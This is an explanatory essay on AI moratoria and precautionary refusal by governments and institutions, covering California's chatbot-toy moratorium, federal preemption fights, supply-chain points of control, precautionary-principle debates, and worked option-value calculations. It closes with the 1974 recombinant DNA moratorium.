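# Moratoria and precautionary refusal in AI: whether they can work once the tools are in use

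## What a moratorium on AI is and what it can stop

A moratorium is a suspension of an activity, for a set time or until stated conditions are met. In artificial intelligence, the word covers measures that vary widely in scope. A state can halt the sale of one product, a branch of the military can tell its staff to stop using chatbots temporarily, and some campaigners want governments to stop companies from training more capable models. The reasoning usually comes from the precautionary principle, a family of rules under which lack of proof of harm is not a sufficient reason to postpone protection. But offices, schools and police forces already use AI, and many buy it from companies outside the territory of whoever wants to stop it. Whether a moratorium can work in those conditions depends a good deal on what it suspends and who has to obey it.

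### Moratorium, ban, refusal and licence

On 10 September 2026, California's governor approved a moratorium on toys with companion chatbots, according to GovBuddy's *Senate Bill No. 867* (2026). For four years, the law suspends the making and selling of such toys for children under 16, according to the Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor’s Desk*. Padilla, who wrote the bill, had first proposed an age limit of 18. He wanted the four years to give the state time to develop safety regulations, according to his office's earlier announcement of the bill.

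A ban is a prohibition with no planned end. For example, Article 5 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, prohibits certain uses because they disproportionately affect people's rights (Global Network Initiative, *4.3.1 “Hard” Governance in AI Deployment*). A moratorium may feel the same to a toymaker, and Reason Foundation's testimony against the California bill, *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026), calls it a ban. That description is fair enough while the law is in force. But the California act also repeals the section it adds to the state's code, so the toys become legal again if legislators do nothing, whereas a ban would stay in place. Supporters who want a moratorium to last therefore have to win over legislators twice. Some moratoria end on a lifting condition instead of a date, meaning some evidence or event that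 ends the suspension, and then it matters a lot who has to produce the evidence.

Precautionary refusal is a decision by those who could build, buy or use a technology not to do so because its risks are unsettled. Some governments, for example, restrict tools such as DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, on official devices over national security concerns, though ordinary citizens in those countries can still use it. Russia, Turkey and China go further and ban certain AI services by blocking them entirely. A refusal can also take the form of a moratorium. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) cites the US Space Force, which in 2023 temporarily barred its own personnel from using generative AI over security worries.

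Licensing bans an activity except for applicants a regulator has individually approved. Some researchers want governments to license every training run above a compute threshold (a limit on the amount of calculation used to train a model), as in aerospace and nuclear energy. Curl and Rozenshtein call the idea speculative. In China, companies must already file a security self-assessment with the Cyberspace Administration of China before they deploy a model. This is close to licensing, but how close depends on whether the agency can reject a filing in practice.

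### The other "AI moratorium"

In American politics since 2025, "AI moratorium" has mostly meant a pause on regulating AI, not on AI itself. A clause in the 2025 House budget bill would have stopped states and localities, for ten years, from enforcing any law "regulating artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems", as quoted in IAPP's *House Commerce Committee floats 10-year moratorium on state-level AI enforcement*. AI companies could have carried on as before, with fewer state and local rules.

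The Senate removed the clause by 99 votes to 1, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, calls the vote a clear rejection but sees persistent pressure behind the debate to centralise authority over AI. Events over the next year and a half support his view. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order creating a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A bipartisan House draft of June 2026 would have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. In July, the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting state ones. None of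 this had become a statute by 29 November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

The two meanings of "moratorium" conflict in one case: when a state has ordered a pause on AI, as California did with toys, a federal suspension of state law could end that pause early. The 2025 clause was worded broadly enough to cover a state's pause on an AI product, depending on how courts read its exceptions. The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, the leading bill at the end of 2026, is much narrower. It would bar new state obligations on developers in three areas (risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting) and would preserve protections for minors, rules for those who deploy and use AI, and the states' own purchasing decisions. California's toy law and a state agency's refusal to buy a system both appear safe under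 that text.

### Where a stop can be applied

A chatbot's answer depends on several people, organisations and machines. Chips in a data centre, often rented from a cloud provider, compute the answer. A developer, the organisation that trained the model, has put it on those machines. A deployer, such as a bank, a hospital or the developer itself, has built a service around the model. An app store may have delivered that service to the user's phone. Each of these is a possible point of control, meaning an actor or object at which an authority applies a stop.

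Curl and Rozenshtein map much the same chain and find that controls become less precise the further upstream they are applied. For tools already in use, timing matters at least as much as precision. Stopping new supplies at the top of the chain mainly affects what companies can build next, while a stop further down affects what people are doing today.

Chips are the easiest part of the AI supply chain to police. Nvidia has 80 to 95 per cent of the market for AI chip design, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90 per cent of advanced chips, and a single Dutch company, ASML, supplies all the extreme ultraviolet machines that leading chip factories need. An authority can count chips and deny them to a buyer, which it cannot do with an algorithm. Krueger (2026), in *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, argues that a stop on AI has to target chips. But if deliveries stopped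 tomorrow, the chips already installed would still run existing models and could still be used to train new ones. A chip stop also affects medical research as much as weapons work. It becomes less effective the longer it lasts, since buyers who cannot get chips invest in other suppliers or learn to use the chips they have more efficiently. Curl and Rozenshtein suggest that the efficiency of DeepSeek's models may be an unintended result of American export controls.

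Large data centres are hard to hide. The biggest training runs use thousands of chips in one place and draw a lot of power, and some sites are visible in satellite images. A halt on construction limits future capacity but leaves existing sites running. An order to switch off an existing site stops its AI services at once, but also stops everything else its tenants run there.

Cloud providers can act faster than anyone above them. They bill by usage, so they already measure what each customer consumes, and they can cut a customer off in real time. The largest providers are American, which gives the US government a reach that few other governments have. That reach does not extend to companies with their own data centres, providers in other countries, or anyone with a powerful enough computer at home. Curl and Rozenshtein also worry that officials could use such a power against companies that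 the governing party dislikes.

A moratorium can order a developer to stop training models or to stop serving them, and people often confuse the two. An order to stop training prevents the next model but leaves current ones in service. An order to stop serving a model takes down every product built on it the same day, including those nobody had complained about. In a few cases of egregious data misuse, American regulators have gone further and ordered companies to delete models they had trained. Rival developers keep operating under any of these orders. In June 2026 the US government placed export controls on the developer Anthropic, which is evidence that a government can restrain a developer on its own soil. *Trump's Anthropic Action Proves International AI Moratorium Is Possible* (Krueger, 2026) takes the step as proof that a worldwide halt is feasible, but an international moratorium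 also has to bind developers in other countries.

Removing an app from an app store stops new installations and updates. Copies already on phones keep working as long as the company's servers respond to them, and most chatbots also have a website. Removal is simple to impose but easy to get around, though it may keep out casual newcomers.

A ban on deployers can be narrow. Several American cities have banned police use of face recognition, and Illinois has banned AI therapy chatbots, without restricting the underlying models or their other customers. Regulators at this level can see the harm where it occurs, and agencies for medicine, transport and employment already have staff and powers. A bill introduced in Tennessee in 2026 would instead apply to developers, making it a felony to train a language model to provide emotional support. The concern is similar to the one in Illinois, but the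 bill would restrict a general-purpose model because of one of its many uses.

Rules for users leave AI tools available and rely on deterrence, which works tolerably for a law firm but badly for someone using an anonymous account through a foreign server. They also tend to apply after the harm is done, and a fine does little for someone whose faked intimate pictures have already spread.

### Hosted and open-weight models

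All of this assumes that someone can switch the model off, but for many models nobody can. A trained model is a large file of numbers, called parameters or "weights". When a model is hosted, this file stays on machines that the developer owns or rents, and users send requests and receive answers over the internet. The developer can cut off access for everyone, for one country or for one customer within minutes.

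The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file, and anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. If the developer later changes its mind, or a court orders it to stop, it can take down the download page and stop issuing new versions. It cannot delete the copies on other people's disks or the altered versions that others have released under new names. An authority enforcing a moratorium then has to act against whoever runs the copies. This is still possible to a degree with the largest open-weight models, because they need expensive servers and most people reach them through a hosting company. A small model can run on a laptop, so there is no hosting company that the authority can order to stop.

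DeepSeek offers a hosted chatbot and also publishes its model's weights. A government that blocks the chatbot stops its citizens' questions from going to the company's servers in China, but other firms can still offer the same model from their own machines. The block therefore largely addresses fears about data but does little about what the model tells people. If the order does not name the harm it is meant to prevent, the same result can be judged a success or a failure.

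### Installed use and Collingridge's dilemma

By the time anyone proposes stopping an AI system, people usually have something to lose. Installed use means the users, contracts, data and work routines that already depend on a system when it is ordered to stop. By 2023, American police had run nearly a million face searches with Clearview AI. Officers have learnt the tool, case files rest on its matches, and perhaps nobody has kept up the older methods. A stop has to deal with each of these separately. A contract may carry a penalty for early exit, and a routine may have no replacement ready.

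David Collingridge, of the Technology Policy Unit at the University of Aston, described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A society can easily change a technology early on, but it cannot foresee the effects that would justify the change, because most of them appear only with wide use. By the time the effects are plain, so many people and institutions have adapted to the technology that changing it is slow and difficult. The historian Thomas P. Hughes similarly observed that society can shape large technical systems fairly freely while they are new, but that once mature, these systems influence how society develops. American cities that grew up after the car are a familiar example.

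Collingridge's dilemma fits AI imperfectly because it treats a technology as one thing with one age. A general-purpose model may be in wide use for years while people are still inventing products that run on it, as they did with chatbot toys. Padilla's office said these toys had recently flooded the market, and researchers had already found some that would discuss sexually explicit topics in depth. Legislators therefore had some evidence of harm before many households had come to rely on the toys, and they could stop the toys without restricting the underlying chatbots. They have no comparable opportunity with chatbots used as office software.

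If a technology's effects only become visible through use, stopping it completely at an early stage cuts off the evidence about them, and the authority may know little more when the moratorium ends than when it began. A moratorium meant to produce knowledge needs some way of gathering evidence, such as supervised trials.

### Three questions to ask of every case

It is harder to establish whether a moratorium reduced an activity than whether people obeyed it, because an agency can comply fully with a halt on something it had barely begun to do. The useful comparison is between what happened and what would have happened without the moratorium, which usually means looking at similar places that didn't issue one.

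Leakage is the share of the suspended activity that continues elsewhere or by other means. Suppose 1,000 employees use a chatbot at work, the employer blocks it, and 600 of them carry on with their own phones. Use falls by 100 per cent in the company's logs, but the true fall is 40 per cent. The leakage is 60 per cent, and the employer can no longer see it. Curl and Rozenshtein make the same point about markets, where rules that bind only established firms may push customers towards less scrupulous ones.

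One test of a moratorium is whether the time is used to make rules. California has four years to write a safety standard for chatbot toys, and if it has none when the moratorium lapses, the toys will return to much the same conditions as before. A delay can also leave the people who asked for it worse off. Colorado passed a law against algorithmic discrimination in 2024, then postponed its start until at least June 2026. In May 2026, the governor signed a replacement built around notices to consumers. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, objected that the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements", Broadband Breakfast reported.

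## Deciding whether to pause: the arguments and a worked calculation

California suspended chatbot toys on early evidence of harm, well short of proof. The usual defence of acting so early is the precautionary principle, but that name covers very different rules, and critics have a good case against some of them. Economists instead ask how much a delay is worth if the authority might learn something from it. A simple calculation with a few small numbers shows their answer and how easily it can reverse.

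### Weak and strong precaution

Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) contains the weak form of the precautionary principle. When there is a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage, governments may not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective protection. This removes one excuse for inaction but doesn't oblige governments to act, and they can still decide that a measure costs too much to be cost-effective.

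The strong form of the precautionary principle puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity, rather than on the public. A group of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists endorsed this position in a 1998 declaration at Wingspread, in Wisconsin. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) remarks in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that everything then depends on what the proposer has to show. In 2002 the president of Friends of the Earth told a US Senate subcommittee that an activity with a significant but uncertain risk should not go ahead until science shows that the damage will not occur. No developer of a general-purpose AI model could meet that standard, because nobody can list everything people will do with the model.

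A moratorium that ends when the developer proves safety is a fairly pure form of strong precaution. California's law is an odd hybrid because it prohibits the toys outright, as strong precaution would, but expires without requiring the makers to prove anything.

### Does the strong form forbid everything?

Sunstein accepts the weak form of the precautionary principle. He thinks it is close to a truism but still useful, because some people do demand certainty before they will spend anything. In one survey, nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that nobody should take costly steps on global warming until its dangers were certain. He objects that the strong form gives no guidance at all, because precautions carry their own risks, so a rule against taking uncertain risks also forbids the precautions.

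Some of those risks come from losing a benefit. Long testing of new medicines protects patients from bad drugs, but it also delays good ones, and some patients die waiting for them. Other risks come from whatever replaces the forbidden thing. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal, and some substitutes for asbestos are known carcinogens. An American regulator worried that strict limits on arsenic in tap water would bankrupt small water companies and drive their customers to private wells with more arsenic.

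The same cases are easy to construct for AI. A hospital that suspends a tool for reading scans may miss tumours the tool would have caught. An employer that blocks a well-run chatbot may push its staff towards a worse one. If the maker of a tool must prove that using it is safe, the same rule requires the advocate of a pause to prove that pausing is safe, and usually neither can.

Sunstein argues that the precautionary principle appeals to people because they overlook part of what is at stake. One cause is loss aversion, the tendency to mind losing something more than missing an equal gain. A new technology's dangers therefore weigh more heavily with people than its benefits, because the dangers threaten what they already have and the benefits are not yet part of it. Sunstein was writing about decisions made before adoption. Once a tool is in use, the bias should run the other way, because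 withdrawing the tool is now the loss. Loss aversion that helped campaigners for a pause before a launch may therefore work against them a year later.

The paralysis argument is most damaging to a rule that any plausible risk can trigger, and few working regulators follow such a rule. Drug agencies put the burden of proof on manufacturers and cause delay, but they regularly approve medicines because manufacturers can meet the standard. In *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, Sachs (2011) defends shifting the burden of proof partly because it makes firms research the risks of what they sell. That is a good argument for AI too, since a developer can usually test its own model more cheaply than an outsider can. But it only settles who should do the testing, and a government still has to decide whether people may use the model during testing.

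### Gardiner's reply and Steel's

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner answered in 2006 by narrowing the precautionary principle until it no longer contradicts itself. He started from maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In his example, option A leads to either $100 or being shot, and option B leads to either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If nobody can say how likely each outcome is, B seems the sensible choice.

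Gardiner recommended maximin only under certain conditions. He took three from John Rawls, who had used the rule in his theory of justice: the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares little for gains above what the cautious option guarantees, and faces unacceptable outcomes under the alternatives. Gardiner added that the threats must be realistic. He thought climate change and genetically modified crops met these conditions. Contributors to Lawfare, a website on law and national security, have since called AI a prime example of a technology that suits a maximin approach.

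Sunstein returned to the question in *‘We simply do not know’*, a later essay that also considers AI. He objects that Gardiner's conditions make the problem too easy. People should remove an unknown risk of catastrophe if they give up almost nothing by doing so, but disputed policies nearly always require giving something up. He writes that eliminating the worst cases for AI would mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. He also observes that genetically modified crops now look badly out of date as an example, which is a reason for caution in applying the argument to a new technology.

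His own conclusion is softer than the 2003 article would suggest. Even without probabilities, an authority can often say how much worse one worst case is than another, and what it would have to give up to avoid the worse one. If the gap is large and the sacrifice modest, he considers maximin reasonable. When the odds of a catastrophe are unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, he accepts strong protective measures, and says "well, so be it" if people end up taking too many precautions.

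Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, agrees that Gardiner's version is close to trivial. He lists the conditions a little differently and includes the requirement that the precaution be sure to prevent the catastrophe. This requirement matters a great deal for AI because a pause in one country does not meet it if a developer elsewhere can cause the same catastrophe.

Steel also rejects several other solutions. Requiring a minimum level of evidence before the principle applies doesn't help, because the evidence that the precaution is harmful may also reach that level. Ranking the duty not to cause harm above the duty to do good doesn't help either, because a government may cause harm by regulating. His own solution is to make the response proportional to the threat, which he judges by two tests. The first, consistency, is that the version of the principle used to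 justify a precaution must not also condemn it. The second, efficiency, is that the cheapest of the precautions that pass the first test should be preferred.

The version "suspend a product if there is some scientific evidence that it seriously harms children" supports a pause on chatbot toys. The pause is consistent with that rule because nobody seems to have comparable evidence that a lack of chatbot toys harms children. The version "suspend a medical tool if there is some evidence that it causes deaths" is harder to apply to the scan reader. If there is also some evidence that patients die when hospitals switch the tool off, the rule counts against suspending it too, and the hospital needs a narrower measure, such as a second reading by a doctor. I think this consistency test is the best reply to Sunstein, but it brings the harms of a pause back into the comparison, and somebody then has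 to weigh them.

Whether the precautionary principle supports a pause depends on what counts as one decision. Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, points out that the principle doesn't specify this. One more firm adopting one more AI system adds very little risk and brings a clear benefit, so the adoption is acceptable under the principle. All the adoptions together may carry a serious risk, and the principle then supports stopping. She compares this with banking, where decades of deregulation left the whole system fragile while it still appeared robust. Politicians with short horizons will tend to judge one deployment at a time, so they may never see a reason to pause.

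### What waiting is worth

Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) gave economists their standard way of thinking about such delays. A government that could flood a valley for a reservoir can still do so next year if it waits, but it cannot get the valley back after flooding it. If the government will know more next year about what the valley is worth, waiting has a value of its own, which economists call quasi-option value, because it keeps the choice open until then. The OECD notes that quasi-option value requires an opportunity to learn, as well as uncertainty and irreversibility. A government that will know no more next year gains no quasi-option value by waiting.

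A hypothetical AI system yields benefits of 10 in each of two periods. It has a 0.3 probability of being harmful, in which case the harm totals 50. The units are arbitrary, both periods count equally, and never deploying the system is worth 0.

Suppose first that nobody can undo the deployment. Deploying now brings 20 in benefits, less an expected harm of 0.3 × 50 = 15, which leaves 5. Because this is positive, an ordinary cost-benefit test would approve the system. Now suppose the authority instead waits one period while researchers find out for certain whether the system is harmful, and deploys it only if it is safe. The authority gives up the first period's benefit of 10 and has a 0.7 chance of getting the second period's 10, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7, which is 2 more than deploying now.

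Waiting has value here only because the authority learns from it. If it waited and learned nothing, a launch in the second period would bring 10 in benefits against the same 15 in expected harm. The harm would not shrink, because a late launch is as permanent as an early one and some of its damage falls later. The authority would do better never to launch, so waiting would be worth 0. Research raises that value to 7, and this increase is the quasi-option value. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, caution against confusing it with the net gain from waiting, which is only 2 here and could be negative in other cases.

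Under Arrow and Fisher's argument, an irreversible step can still be right. With a 0.2 chance of harm, deploying the system would be worth 10 and waiting 8, so the authority should deploy. The two options are equal at 0.25, and deploying is worth more than zero up to 0.4. Between 0.25 and 0.4, the system passes a cost-benefit test, but the authority should still wait because waiting is worth more.

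However, a pause can be worse than no pause if the research it funds is unreliable. Suppose the research never misclassifies a safe system as harmful but detects a harmful one only with probability q. An undetected harmful system yields 10 in benefits and does 50 in harm, a net loss of 40, so waiting is now worth 7 − 0.3 × (1 − q) × 40, or 12q − 5. This exceeds 5 only if q is above five-sixths.

The answer changes again if the deployment can be undone. Suppose half the harm falls in each period. In the first period the system brings a benefit of 10 and an expected harm of 7.5, a net gain of 2.5. By the end of that period the authority knows whether the system is harmful and switches it off if it is, which makes the second period worth 7. Deploying now is worth 9.5 in total and beats waiting, even though the research would have shown whether the system is harmful without any deployment.

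Most real systems fall between the two cases, because even a hosted model can be hard to withdraw once it is in use. In the example, waiting is better if the chance that the system cannot be withdrawn is above five in nine.

### The case for adopting slowly

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) extend this reasoning from a single decision to a whole economy. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If that happens, some of the sectors that have switched will be unable to go back. Their example is secondary education, where it may be impossible to withdraw chatbots even after it becomes clear that they harm learning.

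They assume damage large enough that any sector still able to return to the old technology after a disaster should do so. Before a disaster, a sector should adopt the new technology when

αQ_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O / (ρ − g_O) − (α − δ)Q_N / (ρ − g_N)]

The left side is today's gain, which is the quality of the new technology, Q_N, adjusted by α for how well it suits the sector, minus the quality of the old one, Q_O. The right side is the expected loss. Here μ is society's current belief that a disaster will come, λ is the rate at which it would arrive, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. The bracket gives the size of the loss over all later years, which is the old technology's lost output plus the damage δ in excess of what the new technology produces. Future amounts shrink at the discount rate ρ and grow at the technologies' own rates, g_O and g_N.

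As time passes without a disaster, μ falls and the new technology's advantage over the old one grows. So each sector has a date at which it should adopt, and if sectors differ only in the damage they risk, the least dangerous should adopt first. Adoption starts slowly and speeds up once society is fairly sure that no disaster is coming. This supports pauses in the riskiest sectors but not a permanent ban.

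Faster technical progress can be a reason to go more slowly, because a more capable technology does more damage if it goes wrong. Rapid growth also makes distant benefits so large that a short delay takes away only a small part of the total.

In this model, unregulated firms adopt the technology too fast because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong sectors first. For example, AI-made disinformation could be profitable for a social media company but disastrous for democracy. Taxes set sector by sector would correct this. Acemoglu and Lensman find that a government that can't set such taxes can still do some good by barring the technology from the sectors with the most potential for harm until the risk has fallen far enough. They call the work a first attempt and ask readers to interpret it with caution.

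The argument for a slow start assumes, for simplicity, that society learns at the same speed however many sectors adopt the technology. The defence is that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. If the assumption is wrong, a slow start also slows the learning that was supposed to justify it.

### Harms that only use reveals

Joshua Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, replaces this assumption. In his model, people can discover that a technology is harmful only through its use, and the chance of discovery equals the share of potential users who have adopted it. With no adoption, nobody learns anything, so in the worked example waiting is worth 0 and deploying, worth 5, is the better choice even though nobody can undo it.

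Gans's case for speed becomes stronger if adoption is reversible. Full adoption is then right as long as the probability of harm is below (1 + δ)b / (d + δb), where b is the benefit in each period, d is the harm in each period if the system is harmful, and δ is the weight on the second period. (The January 2024 draft prints a minus sign in the denominator, but the payoffs in its proof give a plus.) With b = 10, d = 25 and δ = 1, the limit is about 0.57. The system's expected value in the first period is negative once the probability of harm passes 0.4, so between 0.4 and 0.57 the authority accepts an expected loss in that period to learn whether the system is harmful.

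Gans still sees a reason for caution when adoption is irreversible. In that case, the best course may be to adopt partially and see what happens. How much a partial rollout helps depends on how quickly it reveals the harm, a point Fisher and Hanemann made about land and oil four decades earlier.

Suppose the authority in the example gives a tenth of users the irreversible system. If a trial of that size is enough to expose any harm, it is worth 6.8, which is better than deploying everywhere at once and almost as good as free research. But if it has only a one-in-ten chance of exposing the harm, as Gans assumes, then finding no harm is such weak evidence that the authority should not expand the trial, which is worth only 0.5. The best rollout would then cover eleven-twelfths of users and be worth 5.08, hardly different from full deployment.

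| Can the authority undo deployment? | How does it learn of harm? | Deploy now | Wait | Better course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Research without use | 5 | 7 | Wait |
| No | Only through use | 5 | 0 | Deploy |
| Yes | Research without use | 9.5 | 7 | Deploy |
| Yes | Only through use | 9.5 | 2.5 | Deploy |

Waiting is the better choice in one of the four rows, so the argument for a pause depends on showing that a real system belongs in that row. Fisher and Hanemann treated this as an empirical question. An oil company has to drill to find out whether there is oil, but biologists can study a forest's medicinal plants without cutting the forest down. Fisher and Hanemann thought that most environmental harms could likewise be studied without first causing them.

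Some AI harms are easier to test for than others. Testers need only talk to a few dozen toys to find out whether they will discuss sex with a child, but they cannot find out that way how five years with such a toy affects a child's friendships. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's work, names misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without real deployment. That seems right about jobs. It is less clear for education, where a government could learn a good deal from a controlled trial in some schools while the rest waited.

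The case for learning by use also has a gap, because harm does not always appear promptly. Gans himself, writing in Business & Finance, recalls Thomas Midgley, who invented both leaded petrol and Freon. Leaded petrol poisoned people and Freon depleted the ozone layer, but governments banned them only after wide use. In a two-period model, full adoption reveals the harm by the second period. If the harm takes twenty years to appear, early adopters have run the risk and the authority still doesn't know whether the system is harmful, while widespread use has made it harder to remove.

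If a tool is already in use, pausing it for one period loses the 2.5 that the reversible system is worth on average, plus any loss from disruption. A pause can still be worthwhile if evidence raises the probability of harm well above 0.4, or if another period of use would make the tool much harder to withdraw. If the loss from disruption is 1, the second reason justifies a pause only when the chance of getting stuck with the tool exceeds seven in nine. An authority that expects to need a pause therefore has a reason to keep the tool easy to remove, for example by keeping older methods in use alongside it.

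### When some people carry on

The calculation so far assumes that everyone obeys the order. If a share L of the suspended use continues anyway, and does proportionally as much good and harm as it would have without the order, that share is worth 5L in the row where waiting is better, and the rest is worth 7(1 − L). The total exceeds the value of deploying everywhere by 2(1 − L), so enforcement has to cost less than that. For the office whose staff moved 60 per cent of their chatbot use to their own phones, the gain would fall from 2 to 0.8. If enforcement costs 0.5, the pause is worthwhile as long as L stays below 75 per cent.

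On these assumptions, if we ignore the cost of enforcement, leakage reduces the benefit of a pause but does not turn it into a loss. The objection that some people will get round the pause is therefore weak on its own, but it is stronger if they end up with something worse. If the substitute has a 0.4 chance of being harmful instead of 0.3, leaked use is worth nothing, and the pause does more harm than good once leakage passes about 29 per cent, even if enforcement is free.

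The formula fails when one leak is enough to cause the whole harm. For example, if somebody could use a model to make a pathogen, one copy in the wrong hands is enough to do all the damage, however many other people comply. If 1 per cent of use leaks, the expected harm is still 15. The other 99 per cent have given up their first period of use for no protection, and may as well start in the second. The pause is then worth 0.2 + 9.9 − 15 = −4.9, compared with 5 for no pause.

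In such a case the authority needs to know the probability p that anything leaks, and the share that leaks hardly matters. A pause that holds is worth 7 and one that fails is worth about −5, so the average is 7 − 12p. Pausing therefore beats deploying only if p is below one in six, before any cost of enforcement. That is hard to achieve when many people could break the pause. Ten developers who each have an independent 2 per cent chance of defying it or losing a copy already bring p to 18 per cent, and a single rival who openly does not pause brings it to 100 per cent. Gardiner's argument does not support a pause here either, since a pause that one outsider can defeat does not guarantee that anyone avoids the worst case.

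A leaky pause might still be useful if it delays the harm and others use the delay to prepare, for instance by stockpiling vaccines. Its defenders would then have to show that the preparation is under way and is worth more than the benefits people give up.

### Benefits forgone, and pauses that never end

The calculation already includes the benefit of 10 lost by waiting through the first period, and the result is sensitive to the size of that benefit. If the system yielded 12 a period instead of 10, deploying the irreversible version would be worth 9 and waiting would be worth 8.4. Advocates of a pause may therefore get the answer wrong if they have studied the harms carefully but only guessed at the benefits. Gans thinks the evidence is lopsided, because numerous studies find that AI raises productivity, especially among less skilled or less experienced workers, while many of the harms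 remain possibilities.

Legal uncertainty can also discourage innovation. Gans cites Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo's finding that patenting on medical implants fell by 35 per cent after a potential extension of product liability. A moratorium may similarly discourage work on related products that it does not cover, an effect the two-period calculations do not include.

They also leave out the fact that most pauses are short compared with the life of a technology, which favours pausing. If the same 20 in benefits is spread over ten periods and the authority waits for one of them, waiting is worth 0.7 × 18 = 12.6, while deploying immediately is still worth 5. But the average doesn't show who is harmed by the delay. A year may be a small part of a medical system's useful life, but a particular patient may have only that year left to live.

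That reply depends on the pause ending. In the two-period example, waiting is worth less than deploying if there is more than a two-in-seven chance that the authority never lifts the suspension even though the system is safe. The chance could be that high for several reasons. Under a strict burden of proof, the developer may be unable to show that the system meets the condition for lifting the pause. If the harm only appears in use, the pause prevents people from gathering the evidence that would end it. Once people are used to doing without the system, loss aversion favours keeping the pause, because they see the missing benefits as forgone gains rather than losses. And an official who wrongly lifts the pause will face identifiable victims, whereas few people will know what they missed if it wrongly stays in place.

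An automatic end date, such as California's, guards against this but creates the opposite danger, that a system returns when time runs out, whether or not anyone has learned that it is safe. In the example, launching the irreversible system in the second period without having learned anything more is worth −5, which is 10 less than launching at the start and 5 less than never launching.

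## Earlier moratoria imposed before a technology was in wide use

In July 1974 a group of leading biologists asked their colleagues around the world to stop two kinds of genetic engineering experiment. Nobody was selling products made with the technique yet, and the pause held for seven months, until the biologists met to reconsider it. In 2001 the US government imposed a milder restriction, refusing to fund some research on human embryonic stem cells. American work in the field fell sharply at first but had largely caught up by 2007. Neither technology was in wide use, so the different outcomes have more to do with who wanted the research stopped, who paid for it and what else scientists could do.

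### One laboratory stops, then a whole field

Recombinant DNA combines pieces of DNA from different sources, often different species. In December 1970 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, started preparing to insert genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, who taught a course Mertz attended in the summer of 1971, feared that the altered bacteria might spread cancer genes among people, and he urged Berg to stop. Mertz gave up the experiment, and Berg held off too.

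Berg's group lost its lead because of this early refusal, as Yi (2025) recounts in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*. In 1973 John Morrow, another of Berg's students, worked with Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, to copy frog DNA inside bacteria. Berg learned of the experiment only after they had finished. Morrow had chosen a frog gene that was unlikely to raise safety worries, so the earlier dispute influenced what he tried, but it did not slow the field.

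Cohen and Boyer had by then also joined pieces of DNA that make bacteria resistant to antibiotics. Biologists who heard about this at a conference in June 1973 asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the dangers, and the Academy turned to Berg. In a letter to the journal *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974) asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, where they did not already have it. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. Berg's committee urged caution with experiments like Morrow's, which put other animal DNA into bacteria, but did not ask scientists to stop them.

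Scientists could resume once someone had better evaluated the hazards, or once they had adequate ways to stop the new molecules from spreading. The signatories also called for an international meeting early the next year and asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, to set up a committee to test the hazards and write guidelines. They acknowledged that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen as a result.

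Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Full compliance is hard to verify because the signatories arranged no inspections. It is plausible, though, because academic scientists do experiments to publish them, and publishing one covered by the moratorium would have exposed whoever had done it. It is harder to tell how much research the pause prevented, since it covered two new kinds of experiment for seven months and no comparable group of biologists carried on.

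The moratorium covered experiments but not business, so Stanford broke no promise when it applied for a patent on the basic techniques in November 1974 on behalf of Cohen and Boyer, who had both signed the letter. The US patent office allowed most of the claims on the process the following March, and a year later Boyer co-founded Genentech, one of the first genetic engineering companies. By the time the government had written rules, some of the scientists who had to follow them had a commercial reason to move quickly.

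### What ended the pause

About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide whether to lift the moratorium. They agreed, though not unanimously, that most of the research should go ahead under strict precautions. Some experiments with antibiotic resistance genes remained off limits. The NIH turned the recommendations into guidelines, which its director, Donald Fredrickson, released on 23 June 1976.

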